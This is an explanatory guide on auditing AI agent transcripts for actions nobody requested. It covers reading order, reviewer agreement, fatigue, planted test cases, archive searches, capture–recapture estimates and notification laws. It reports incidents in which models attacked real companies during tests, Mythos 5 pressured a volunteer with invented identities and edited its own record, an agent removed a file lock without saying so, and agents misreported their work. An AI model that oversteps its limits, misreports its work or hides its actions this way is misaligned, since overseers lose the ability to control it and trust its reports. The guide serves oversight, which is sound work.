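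A sample also represents only the list it was drawn from. Anthropic's first search for incidents in its cybersecurity tests covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from tests that also turned out to have internet access. The company later found a fourth incident in that set. Some of the transcripts selected for a sample may also be missing. Under ISA 530, if an auditor cannot examine a selected item and has no suitable alternative check, they must count it as an error. Reviewers of agents could at least report missing transcripts separately, because replacing them with complete ones would hide any tendency for logging to fail in runs that went wrong.

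### The order in which to read a transcript

A transcript presents events in the order the agent experienced them, with the agent's explanations throughout and a summary at the end. A reviewer should use a different order:

1. **The request and standing instructions.** The reviewer writes down what the agent was allowed to change, send and read, before looking at anything it did.
2. **Changes in independent logs.** The reviewer compares these with the list and marks any that it does not cover.
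3. **Tool calls and their results.** The reviewer starts with the calls around each unexplained change, then looks for sensitive records that the agent opened and for attempts that failed.
4. **The agent's own account.** The reviewer reads the reasoning text and final summary, and checks their claims against the first three steps.

The reviewer reads the request and lists the actions it covers before reading the log, because the request's meaning is easy to stretch in hindsight. A reviewer who already knows that the agent canceled a hotel room may decide that "Book me a train to Boston" covers travel arrangements in general. A reviewer who wrote the list beforehand would have to add the cancellation to it, and would probably notice doing so.

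The auditor reads the agent's summary last because it leaves out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,115 real coding sessions and found that the agent's final summary mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical summary made four claims. But when an agent had departed from its stated plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than the log. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had searched the test files but never run them. In another, it reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload.

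Developers notice some of these errors themselves. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something a coding agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 23% of them and gone beyond the stated scope in 10%.

An agent can also describe an action accurately and still make it sound routine. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes a simulated session in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra tried to edit a locked file. It correctly identified the lock as a deliberate protection, removed it and edited the file, presenting each step as an ordinary repair of file permissions. Over the next 60 messages, it neither mentioned removing the lock nor restored it. A reviewer following this commentary could easily mistake the work for maintenance,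 but one who began with the list of changes would see that the agent had removed a protection without being asked.

Reasoning text also belongs in the last step, because it misled both Anthropic's monitor and its researchers about the cybersecurity incidents. None of these studies compared different reading orders, so the evidence for this one is indirect.

### How often readers agree

If two careful people label the same transcript differently, at least one of their labels is a poor standard for judging a model. How often they disagree depends heavily on the question they are answering.

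Readers agree most about narrow factual questions. People labeling runs for *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for agents that use tools, agreed 98.6% of the time on whether an agent had misused a tool, but gave the same helpfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 3, only 49.6% of the time. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of readers agreed on 128 of 160 runs (80%) when judging whether an agent had respected the stated limits on its authority and safety, a question close to the one in log review.

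Causes and consequences are harder to judge. Two researchers on Tang and colleagues' study agreed on the severity of the damage in 71% of a sample of episodes and on the cause in 65%. Readers also struggle to identify where a run went wrong. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had students find the step that caused each long run to fail. Two readers of the same run chose the same step in 40% of cases, and in 38% their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

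Raw agreement can be misleading when cases are rare. If two readers each flagged 5% of runs at random, they would still agree on about 90% of them, because both would leave most runs unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for the two random readers and 1 for two readers who always agree. The human and model verdicts that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agreed 56% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19, which indicates much weaker agreement than the percentage suggests.

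*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest published figures for agreement between readers. Three people labeled 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer, with a kappa of 0.84 on a version of the measure for more than two readers. Many of the cases were fairly clear, since more than half of the actions labeled as misaligned followed malicious instructions that researchers had put on the screen. Under the guidelines, readers also had to accept any action that could plausibly support the user's objective. This rule makes labels more consistent, but it would excuse many extra actions, such as canceling a hotel room, which could plausibly be part of rearranging a trip.

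Human readers disagree with each other, which also limits how often a company can expect a model to agree with them. Individual readers in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* agreed with the model judge in 78% of comparisons, almost as often as they agreed with each other. A single reader's disagreement with a model is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong.

### Attention, confidence and fatigue

Readers are often unaware of what they have missed. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a hidden fault remained. A better display may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which people missed errors in long records of agents' actions, and a redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. A company should not use a reviewer's confidence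 as evidence that a transcript is clean.

Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is time spent fixing the fault, so a minimum reading time might not improve results. But a reviewer who finishes 30-minute transcripts in two minutes is probably not reading them.

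Attention also seems to fade quickly when nothing goes wrong. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. These samples are small, but the pattern is a bad sign for log review, where a reader may see hundreds of clean transcripts between real cases.

Reviewers who check flags have a related problem, alert fatigue. If 95% of flags are false, a reviewer who dismisses every one without looking will be right 95% of the time. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unhelpful, so overriding them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss the important ones.

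On August 31, 2026, Anthropic reported that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives. The flags came from automated monitors that looked for flawed environments, the simulated tasks in which Anthropic partly trains its models. A flawed environment can reward a model for cheating. A person had to decide whether each flag was correct, and by spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. Because of the wrong dismissals, flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

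Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April and, during the freeze, flagged problems, including cheating and broken tasks, in more than 10% of those in use. With so many real faults, reviewers had less reason than usual to assume that a flag was false. Anthropic does not say how many flags they wrongly dismissed or why, but fatigue and pressure to keep training on schedule are possible explanations. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags and trying to reduce the number of false ones.

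### Making human review more reliable

The most direct remedy is a second reader. If each reader independently recognizes 40% of cases, two together will find 64%, because the chance that both miss a case is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The real gain is likely to be smaller, since some cases are hard for everyone. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught between 8% and 75% of hidden faults, depending on the task.

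The second reader should not know what the first one decided. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two experts labeled each output without seeing each other's labels, any automated score or the model's name. A third expert settled uncertain cases. A company that cannot afford two readers for every run could give the second reader all the runs the first one marked, mixed with some the first one passed. Rereading the marked runs matters because a human reader's false alarms, like a detector's, can easily outnumber the real cases.

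To measure how much a reader misses, someone outside the review plants transcripts that contain a known unrequested action and counts how many the reader finds. If the reader finds 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate, r, is 60%. Finding nothing else in 3,000 runs then puts the upper limit on prevalence at about 0.17%, instead of the 0.1% that would apply if the reader missed nothing. But with only 20 planted cases, the reader's true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The company must also remove the planted cases before it calculates prevalence.

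The planted actions have to be realistic. Ning and colleagues made theirs by adding an unwanted action to a normal run and replaying the whole run, so that everything afterward reflected the change. In one example, a user asks an agent to extract the subtitles from a video, and the agent does so, then deletes the original video as if cleaning up. A reader who has learned to spot crude plants, such as an agent suddenly emptying a bank account, may still miss this one.

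Planted cases also give readers something to find and let the company tell them how they did. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught 28% of hidden faults in the first round. After seeing their results, they caught 51% in the second, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

A reviewer who dismisses a flag should write down why, naming the log entry and quoting the words in the request or standing instructions that account for the action. Nobody can check a dismissal that only says "false positive". Lim and Neo's study shows what written reasons can reveal. A human reader checked 30 transcripts without seeing the automated judge's verdicts, and could answer "can't tell" when the evidence was insufficient. On the question of whether an agent had edited files when the user had only asked questions, the reader disagreed with the judge on 3 of 10 transcripts,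 and after weighting, the judge's precision appeared to be only 55%.

The written explanations showed that all three disagreements had the same cause. In each case, the agent had changed only comments or documents, and the reader had considered those edits too minor to count, although the rule covered any edit. Lim and Neo kept the rule and concluded that the reader had misapplied it. Another organization might reasonably change the rule instead, but it would also need written explanations to discover the problem.

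A second person should also reread a random sample of dismissed flags. If a company dismissed 1,000 flags last month and 5 of a random 50 turn out to be real, about 100 of the dismissed flags were probably real. This check would have given Anthropic an early warning about its training environments.

People outside the team that runs the agent should make the final decision, because each confirmed finding may bring that team extra work, a delay or embarrassment. The team should still answer factual questions, since it knows best what its requests meant. A firm too small for a separate audit team could have two departments review each other's agents.

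## Confirming a finding and searching for others like it

A reviewer who thinks a flag is correct still has to establish what the agent changed and whether anybody asked for it. If nobody did, the company has to repair the damage, tell the people affected and check its records for similar cases. For the run in which the travel agent canceled the manager's hotel room, the steps would be:

1. **Preserve the records.** The reviewer copies the transcript, the standing instructions, the agent's settings and the relevant independent logs to a place the agent cannot reach, and suspends automatic deletion. The copy should include the web pages and files the agent read, because their owners may change them. It should also name the exact model version, which investigators need if they want to rerun the agent.
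2. **Confirm the effect.** The reviewer checks the hotel's own booking system for the cancellation and any other changes.
3. **Ask the requester.** The manager explains what they wanted done about the hotel before learning what the agent did.
4. **Look for an instruction that explains the action.** The reviewer searches everything the agent read, including messages from other agents, web pages and files, for text that could have led to the cancellation.
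5. **Contain and reverse the action.** The company takes away the agent's permission to cancel bookings and restores the reservation.
6. **Notify the people affected.** In this case, that may be only the manager.
7. **Search past records.** The company looks for other bookings that the agent canceled without a request.

If the agent is still running, containment cannot wait for the other steps. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such a case. On the morning of July 28, 2026, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run of the test and isolated the machines. They reviewed the full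 set of runs over the following hours and days.

The same case shows why a reviewer should copy outside records early. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An investigator who looked at the project's page afterward might have seen only the edited version.

The fourth step matters because an instruction can come from an unexpected place. One agent in the UK test left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. A reviewer who read only a later run's original instructions would not have found out why that run's agent did this.

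The cancellation is still unrequested if the agent was following an instruction that an outsider hid in a web page, but the cause affects what the company should do next. If it was a hidden instruction, the company would block the page and look for every other run that read it. If it was the parent agent's instruction to "fix any problems," the company would look for other sub-agents that received similar wording.

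### Who has to be told, and how soon

An affected organization may not know that anything has happened. On July 24, Anthropic identified three incidents in which its models had entered other organizations' systems, and on July 27 it tried to notify all three organizations. The two it reached had not detected the activity, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had contacted.

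Most notification laws apply to certain kinds of harm, regardless of whether a person or an agent caused them. Canceling one hotel room would not trigger any of the duties below.

| Law | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, such as an agent emailing one customer's records to another | 72 hours after becoming aware, to the regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely; without undue delay to the people affected if the risk is high |
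| HIPAA Breach Notification Rule (US) | A breach of unsecured health information | Without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery, to patients; to the government on the same schedule if 500 or more people are affected |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier AI model, such as a loss of control that injures somebody | 15 days after the developer discovers it; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
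| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Generally 15 days after the provider becomes aware, and less for deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The AI Act's duty will matter mainly once the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version of the GDPR is in force.

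The deadlines also differ in when they start. EU data protection regulators consider an organization aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, so an unchecked flag may not start the 72 hours, though the organization has to investigate promptly. HIPAA is stricter and treats a breach as discovered on the day the organization would have known about it with reasonable diligence. A clinic that never reads its agent's logs could therefore miss the deadline before anyone there learns of the breach.

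When an agent enters another organization's system, that organization may have its own duties to its customers. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model downloaded the email addresses of a real company's users and deleted an account. The company could not warn those users until somebody told it what had happened. An agent's operator should therefore notify the affected organization as soon as it confirms the effect, without waiting to find out why the agent acted.

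### The diagnosis Anthropic withdrew

All three of Anthropic's July incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then recognized that the company was real and stopped.

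On July 30, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the models' conduct. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been told there was no internet and had treated real systems as part of the exercise.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their surroundings. It now saw both biased reasoning and recklessness about possible harm in the models' behavior. The July analysis had been preliminary and limited because the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

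The setup was still partly to blame. Anthropic continues to think that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been sealed. But sealing them would not fix a model that explains away evidence, and the same model may work in places where internet access is necessary. The diagnosis therefore affects both the repair and the search for other cases. Investigators need to look at the tests that shared the open connection and, if the model's conduct was also at fault, at its other work too.

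A reviewer can confirm a finding without establishing the agent's motive. Nobody had asked the models to attack real companies, so the attacks were unrequested whether or not the models thought the companies were real. Until there is better evidence, the reviewer should record that "the agent wrote that the target was simulated," rather than that the agent believed it.

### Rerunning the agent from the middle of a transcript

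Better evidence can come from experiments on the model itself, sometimes called model forensics. One method, resampling, restarts the model partway through a transcript to find out what influences its next actions:

1. Choose a point shortly before the action, and keep the transcript up to there.
2. Replace the agent's tools with simulated ones, so that nothing real can change.
3. Let the same model continue from that point many times, and count how often it takes the action.
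4. Change one thing in the transcript, repeat the test and compare the counts.

Suppose the travel agent cancels the hotel room in 14 of 20 replays, but in only 1 of 20 after the reviewer deletes the instruction to "fix any problems." The instruction is then a likely cause, and the company should rewrite it. If the count had stayed at 14, the reviewer would have to look for another cause, such as the standing instructions or the model's training.

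Anthropic used this method to separate two possible reasons for Opus 4.7's attack. In the unmodified replays, the model acted against the real company's website 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that made the company look more obviously real barely changed the rate, to 67%. Adding a notice from the site that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was read-only. A firmer note in the user's message reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so its behavior seems to have depended on whether it had permission. A clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the attack.

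Mythos 5 responded differently. When it was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the systems might be real in about 11% of replays, and stronger evidence that they were real raised that share to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time regardless of how strong the evidence was. If a belief that the systems were simulated had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less frequent. Only an unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading its package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it searched for a simulated way to upload it.

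The timing of an instruction mattered too. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. A limit stated at the start of a long task may therefore influence a model less than a reviewer would assume from reading the instructions.

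Resampling also corrected a favorable impression of one model. In July, Anthropic noted that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped on its own after recognizing a real company, and described the pattern as consistent with more advanced models behaving better. When Anthropic later replayed the run from that moment, the model backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but the original transcript probably recorded a lucky outcome, and a single run, good or bad, is weak evidence for a general claim.

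These experiments have limits. A replay starts from a transcript that may already contain hours of harmful actions, which can encourage the model to continue. Simulated tools cannot reproduce the original environment exactly, and a model may notice the difference. Language models graded most outcomes because there were too many for people to check. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, since a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other.

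### Questioning the model and examining its internals

Investigators can also pause a transcript, insert a question as if a person had interrupted the run, and sample the model's answers. This is easy to do, but small changes in the question can change the answers. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorized to access the real company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that the authorization did not cover such a system.

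The second answer may not be a reliable confession, because a pointed question can lead a model, like a person, to give the answer the questioner seems to want. The concession shows that the model could recognize the lack of permission when somebody raised it. But the model may not have considered permission during the attack, since its reasoning text hardly ever mentioned it.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7% of those cases. At least some of these contradictory answers must have been wrong, so we cannot determine from them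 what the model believed.

A better use of questions is to test whether the model could have understood the evidence. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the incident's tool results one at a time, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently read the evidence correctly, but something during the run had changed how it did so.

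Developers with access to a model's internal activity can try to examine it directly. Anthropic used a tool that converts this activity into written descriptions. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated at 234 points in the transcript, and at 44 of them (19%) the descriptions suggested that the environment was real. This may indicate doubts that the model did not write down. However, the tool sometimes produces descriptions that have no basis in the model's activity, and Anthropic considers the result only weak evidence. Most companies could not use this method because they rent their models from a developer.

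### The UK institute's investigation

AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5, and the other was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept its malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real-world harm.

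The setup was again part of the cause. A mistake in some of the instructions led agents to conclude they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But in other runs, an agent did the same even though it had what it needed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the most serious run. When a run becomes too long for a model to process at once, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary to indicate that the volunteer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

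After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the other six models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm.

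The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the volunteer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The researchers also left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often for its behavior to be informative. Even so, the experiment is a strong reason not to close a case just because an agent can state the rule it was supposed to follow.

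Järviniemi and colleagues also checked whether the model's arguments made sense. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the volunteer was an AI. But a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. For any excuse in a transcript, a reviewer can ask whether the agent would have seen the same thing if the excuse were false. In every justification the researchers classed as clearly invalid, the error favored the conclusion that the volunteer was simulated.

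Anthropic published its own assessment of the nine Mythos 5 runs on October 23. The two organizations shared findings while they worked but reported separately.

### Anthropic's search of its archive

Anthropic had not been looking for incidents of this kind before July. It monitored its internal coding agents and watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those built by other companies.

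A random sample was unlikely to include incidents this rare. The three July incidents involved 6 runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of those 6 runs, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

Anthropic began the full search because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic started reviewing the 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after seeing signs that Claude had done so in some runs. By the next day, it had identified the three incidents, the earliest from April. The evidence had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

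Anthropic relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered only in August while assembling records to share with METR for an outside investigation. That set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In that run, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to end the task seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to continue, and eventually gained control of a machine belonging to an unrelated organization. The owner learned of this only after Anthropic found the transcript, at least six months later.

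Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as many tests unrelated to hacking, training runs and sub-agent logs. The first scan, for internet addresses, left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

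Finding all four incidents again is only mildly encouraging, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. Even if the four had been a random sample of all such incidents, finding 4 out of 4 would be consistent with a recall as low as about 40%.

METR has broader access for its investigation of the incidents than outsiders usually get. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. AISI is also giving METR access to its transcripts for an independent review.

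METR has since published a narrower assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, not on an investigation of the incidents. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

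### Missing transcripts and the wrong filter

The July search missed the January incident because it did not include that transcript, so a better monitor would not have helped. Anthropic had chosen which transcripts to search based on where it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That selection was unreliable, since the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which tests were connected.

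A company can reduce this risk by building its list of runs from a source that does not depend on anyone's idea of where the problem lies, such as the model provider's bills. If the provider charged for 120,000 runs last quarter and the archive contains 112,000, a search of the archive will miss 8,000 runs. The company should then find out which teams, contractors or sub-agents produced them. It should also check the count for each month and each system separately, because duplicates in one place can hide a gap in another.

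Preparing records for an outside investigator has a similar effect, since the investigator is likely to ask whether the set is complete. A company without one could have a second team draw up the list independently and then compare the two lists.

A complete archive is still not enough if the first filter selects for the wrong sign. Anthropic's filter suited its question but would work poorly for other unrequested actions. An agent that deleted a colleague's files on an internal server might leave no web address. An agent that ran a script that read its destination from a file would not leave one either. Anything the filter missed is among the 472 million transcripts that Claude never read.

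Reading a random sample of the rejected transcripts would not be enough. If a reviewer read 3,000 of them and found no cases, the rule of three implies that there could still be as many as about 470,000.

Adding a second filter that looks for a different sign would be more useful. The January run contained eight attempts to abandon the task, so a search for repeated failed attempts to quit would probably have flagged it without any reference to the internet. Other useful signs might be an agent using a different account after a refusal, or registering a new account for itself. Any transcript that one of the filters flags should go to the stronger model, because requiring two signs would discard more real cases.

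Searching the independent logs can also find cases that a bad filter misses. AISI's alert came from network traffic, not from anything the agent wrote. A company could start with its records of outgoing connections, list the connections to destinations that no task required, and trace each one back to a run. A connection that matches no run would also reveal a gap in the archive. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 of its past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behavior. AISI paused its riskiest tests in the meantime and resumed most of its testing around October 1 with tighter network controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

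A clean result from the second stage applies only to the kind of case that stage searches for. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing as serious as the four attacks, but this did not rule out milder cases. Nineteen days after publishing that result, the company found the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Its October report included the tip with other milder cases, such as the visa applications and the unpaid database fee.

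The two results are compatible, because a model told to look for attacks on outside systems could reasonably pass over a web form. A company should therefore record what it searched for along with what it found. "We found no other break-ins in the transcripts we searched" is better than "We found no other incidents" because somebody can check it, while readers of the broader statement may assume that the search would also have turned up a canceled hotel room.

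## Comparing the methods and estimating what they miss

No single method finds every kind of unrequested action, so a company has to combine several and estimate how many cases all of them miss. The table compares the four main methods. The delays shown are based on automated checks running every day and people reading a sample once a month.

| Method | What it needs | What it finds best | What it misses by construction | Cost | Delay |
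|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | The request, a list of permitted effects and independent logs | Extra changes and messages, even common ones | Actions that a vague request could cover, or that the compared logs omit | Little computing, but staff have to write the lists | Hours to days |
| Anomaly detection | Past runs by the same model version | Rare or extreme actions | Unrequested actions that are common or look ordinary | Least computing, but many false flags | Minutes to a day, longer after a model update |
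| Model reading | Full transcripts, requests and standing instructions | Actions that conflict with the meaning of a request | Actions missing from the transcript, and excuses the model accepts | Moderate | Hours to days |
| Hand audit | Trained readers and a random sample | Common behavior, and errors by the other methods | Nearly all rare actions, because few enter the sample | 20 to 30 minutes of reading per run | Up to a month |

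Running a method more often does not help it detect the kinds of actions it misses. Anomaly detection run hourly instead of daily would find a rare unrequested action sooner, but it would still miss a common one.

### Five cases and four methods

Suppose a company's agents complete 200,000 runs in a month, and five things happen that nobody requested:

- A support agent adds a $25 credit to nearly all of its 10,000 refunds.
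- A travel agent cancels a manager's hotel room while booking a train.
- A scheduling agent opens a patient's psychiatric notes while moving an appointment.
- An email agent, told to "sort out my inbox," accepts a supplier's price increase.
- A coding agent runs a cleanup script that also copies a customer list to an unfamiliar server. The transcript shows only that the script ran.

The company checks payments, messages, changed records and sensitive lookups against requests. It also scores every run for unusual tool use and network destinations, has a language model read every transcript, and has people read 300 random runs. The results below are invented but follow from how each method works.

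| Case | Reconciliation | Anomaly detection | Model reading | Hand audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund credits | Yes. No request or policy covers them | No. Nearly every refund has one | Perhaps. The model may consider them good service | Yes. About 15 of the 300 runs have one |
| Hotel cancellation | Yes. It matches no request | No. The agent cancels bookings on request every day | Yes. The manager asked only for a train | Very unlikely |
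| Psychiatric notes | Yes. Moving an appointment does not require them | Yes. Scheduling agents almost never open them | Yes. Nothing in the request accounts for them | Very unlikely |
| Price increase | No. The list has to allow replies | No. The agent sends many similar emails | Yes. Sorting an inbox does not include agreeing to prices | Very unlikely |
| Customer list | No. The list does not cover network connections | Yes. No earlier run contacted that server | No. The transcript does not show the upload | Very unlikely |

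Only model reading finds the price increase, and only anomaly detection finds the upload. Any particular run has a 0.15% chance of being in the hand audit's sample, so the audit finds only the credits, which reconciliation also catches. The company still needs the audit to check whether the other methods' verdicts are right.

With a small change, all four methods would have missed the last case. If the script had copied the customer list to a storage service that the agents use every day, the destination would not have looked unusual, and a person reading the transcript would have had no more evidence than the model.

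### Planting cases to measure a whole review

Planted cases can measure an entire review as well as a single reader. Someone outside the review team copies some ordinary runs, adds an unrequested action to each, and puts the copies into the logs before the first filter runs. If the review finds 35 of 50 planted cases, its estimated recall is 70%. If it also confirmed 42 real cases that month, the estimated total is 42 / 0.7 = 60, so the review missed about 18. With only 50 planted cases, the true recall could be from about 55% to 82%, which puts the total between about 51 and 76.

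The average can also hide a complete failure. Suppose the 50 planted cases included ten of each kind in the five-case test, with the uploads going to the familiar storage service. The review might find all ten refund credits, all ten hotel cancellations, nine lookups of psychiatric notes, six price increases and no uploads. Overall recall would be 35 out of 50, or 70%, but that figure would apply to real cases only if the five kinds occurred in the same proportions. A company should therefore report recall for each kind of action, even though ten cases of each are too few for a precise figure.

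Planted cases cover only failures that somebody has thought of. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of METR's assessment of four AI companies, reports a catch rate of more than 80% for monitors in artificial scenarios. A company with a similar catch rate could still miss an attack like Mythos 5's if none of its planted transcripts contained an agent arguing persuasively that its target was simulated.

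### Capture–recapture

Comparing two reviews of the same logs doesn't require guessing what real cases look like. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one review finds 40 unrequested actions, a separate review finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first review found 20 of the second review's 30 cases, which suggests that its recall is about two-thirds. If its 40 cases are two-thirds of the total, the total is 60. In general, with n₁ and n₂ cases found and m in common:

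estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together, the reviews found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different cases, so about 10 are unseen. A common approximation for the variance of the estimate is:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

Here the variance is about 26, so the standard error, its square root, is about 5. The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the number of unseen cases could plausibly be anything from 0 to 20. With an overlap of only two or three cases, the range would be too wide to be useful.

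The method assumes that a case found by one review is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both reviews tend to find the same easy cases, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 cases, 50 easy and 50 subtle, and each review finds 80% of the easy ones and 4% of the subtle ones. Each review finds 42 cases, and about 32 appear on both lists, so together they find about 52. The estimated total is 42 × 42 / 32 ≈ 55, which implies that about 3 cases are unseen, when the actual number is about 48.

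The size of the error depends on how strongly the two reviews' chances of finding a case rise and fall together. If p₁ and p₂ are their average chances and C is the covariance between them, then:

estimated total ≈ true total × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + C)

When C is positive, the estimate is too low. Two language models with the same instructions would probably have a high C, so a company should pair reviews that use different evidence, such as reconciliation with independent logs and a model's reading of transcripts. Even these will miss some of the same actions, so the estimate is better treated as a minimum.

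Other errors make the estimate too high. This happens when one review covers mostly payments and the other mostly emails, because few cases will appear on both lists. False flags also raise the estimate, so the lists should contain only confirmed findings.

The formula would be misleading for Anthropic's archive searches because they were not independent. The first search found three attacks, and the second, wider search found those three and a fourth. The formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 attacks, which implies that none were missed. But Anthropic already knew about all four when it designed the second search.

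### Outside checks on monitoring

A company's estimate of its own recall can also be wrong because some runs never reach the review. METR has checked the monitoring at two AI developers in different ways.

Its October 20 review of Anthropic's August risk report was the more limited check. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's offline monitoring, how it was tested and its limitations. Jurkovic and colleagues, who describe their work as relatively lightweight, could assess Anthropic's arguments but had only the company's internal report to work from.

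They could not independently establish from that report how much of Anthropic's agent activity reached a monitor or how many cases the monitor missed. METR made minor edits after comments from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions.

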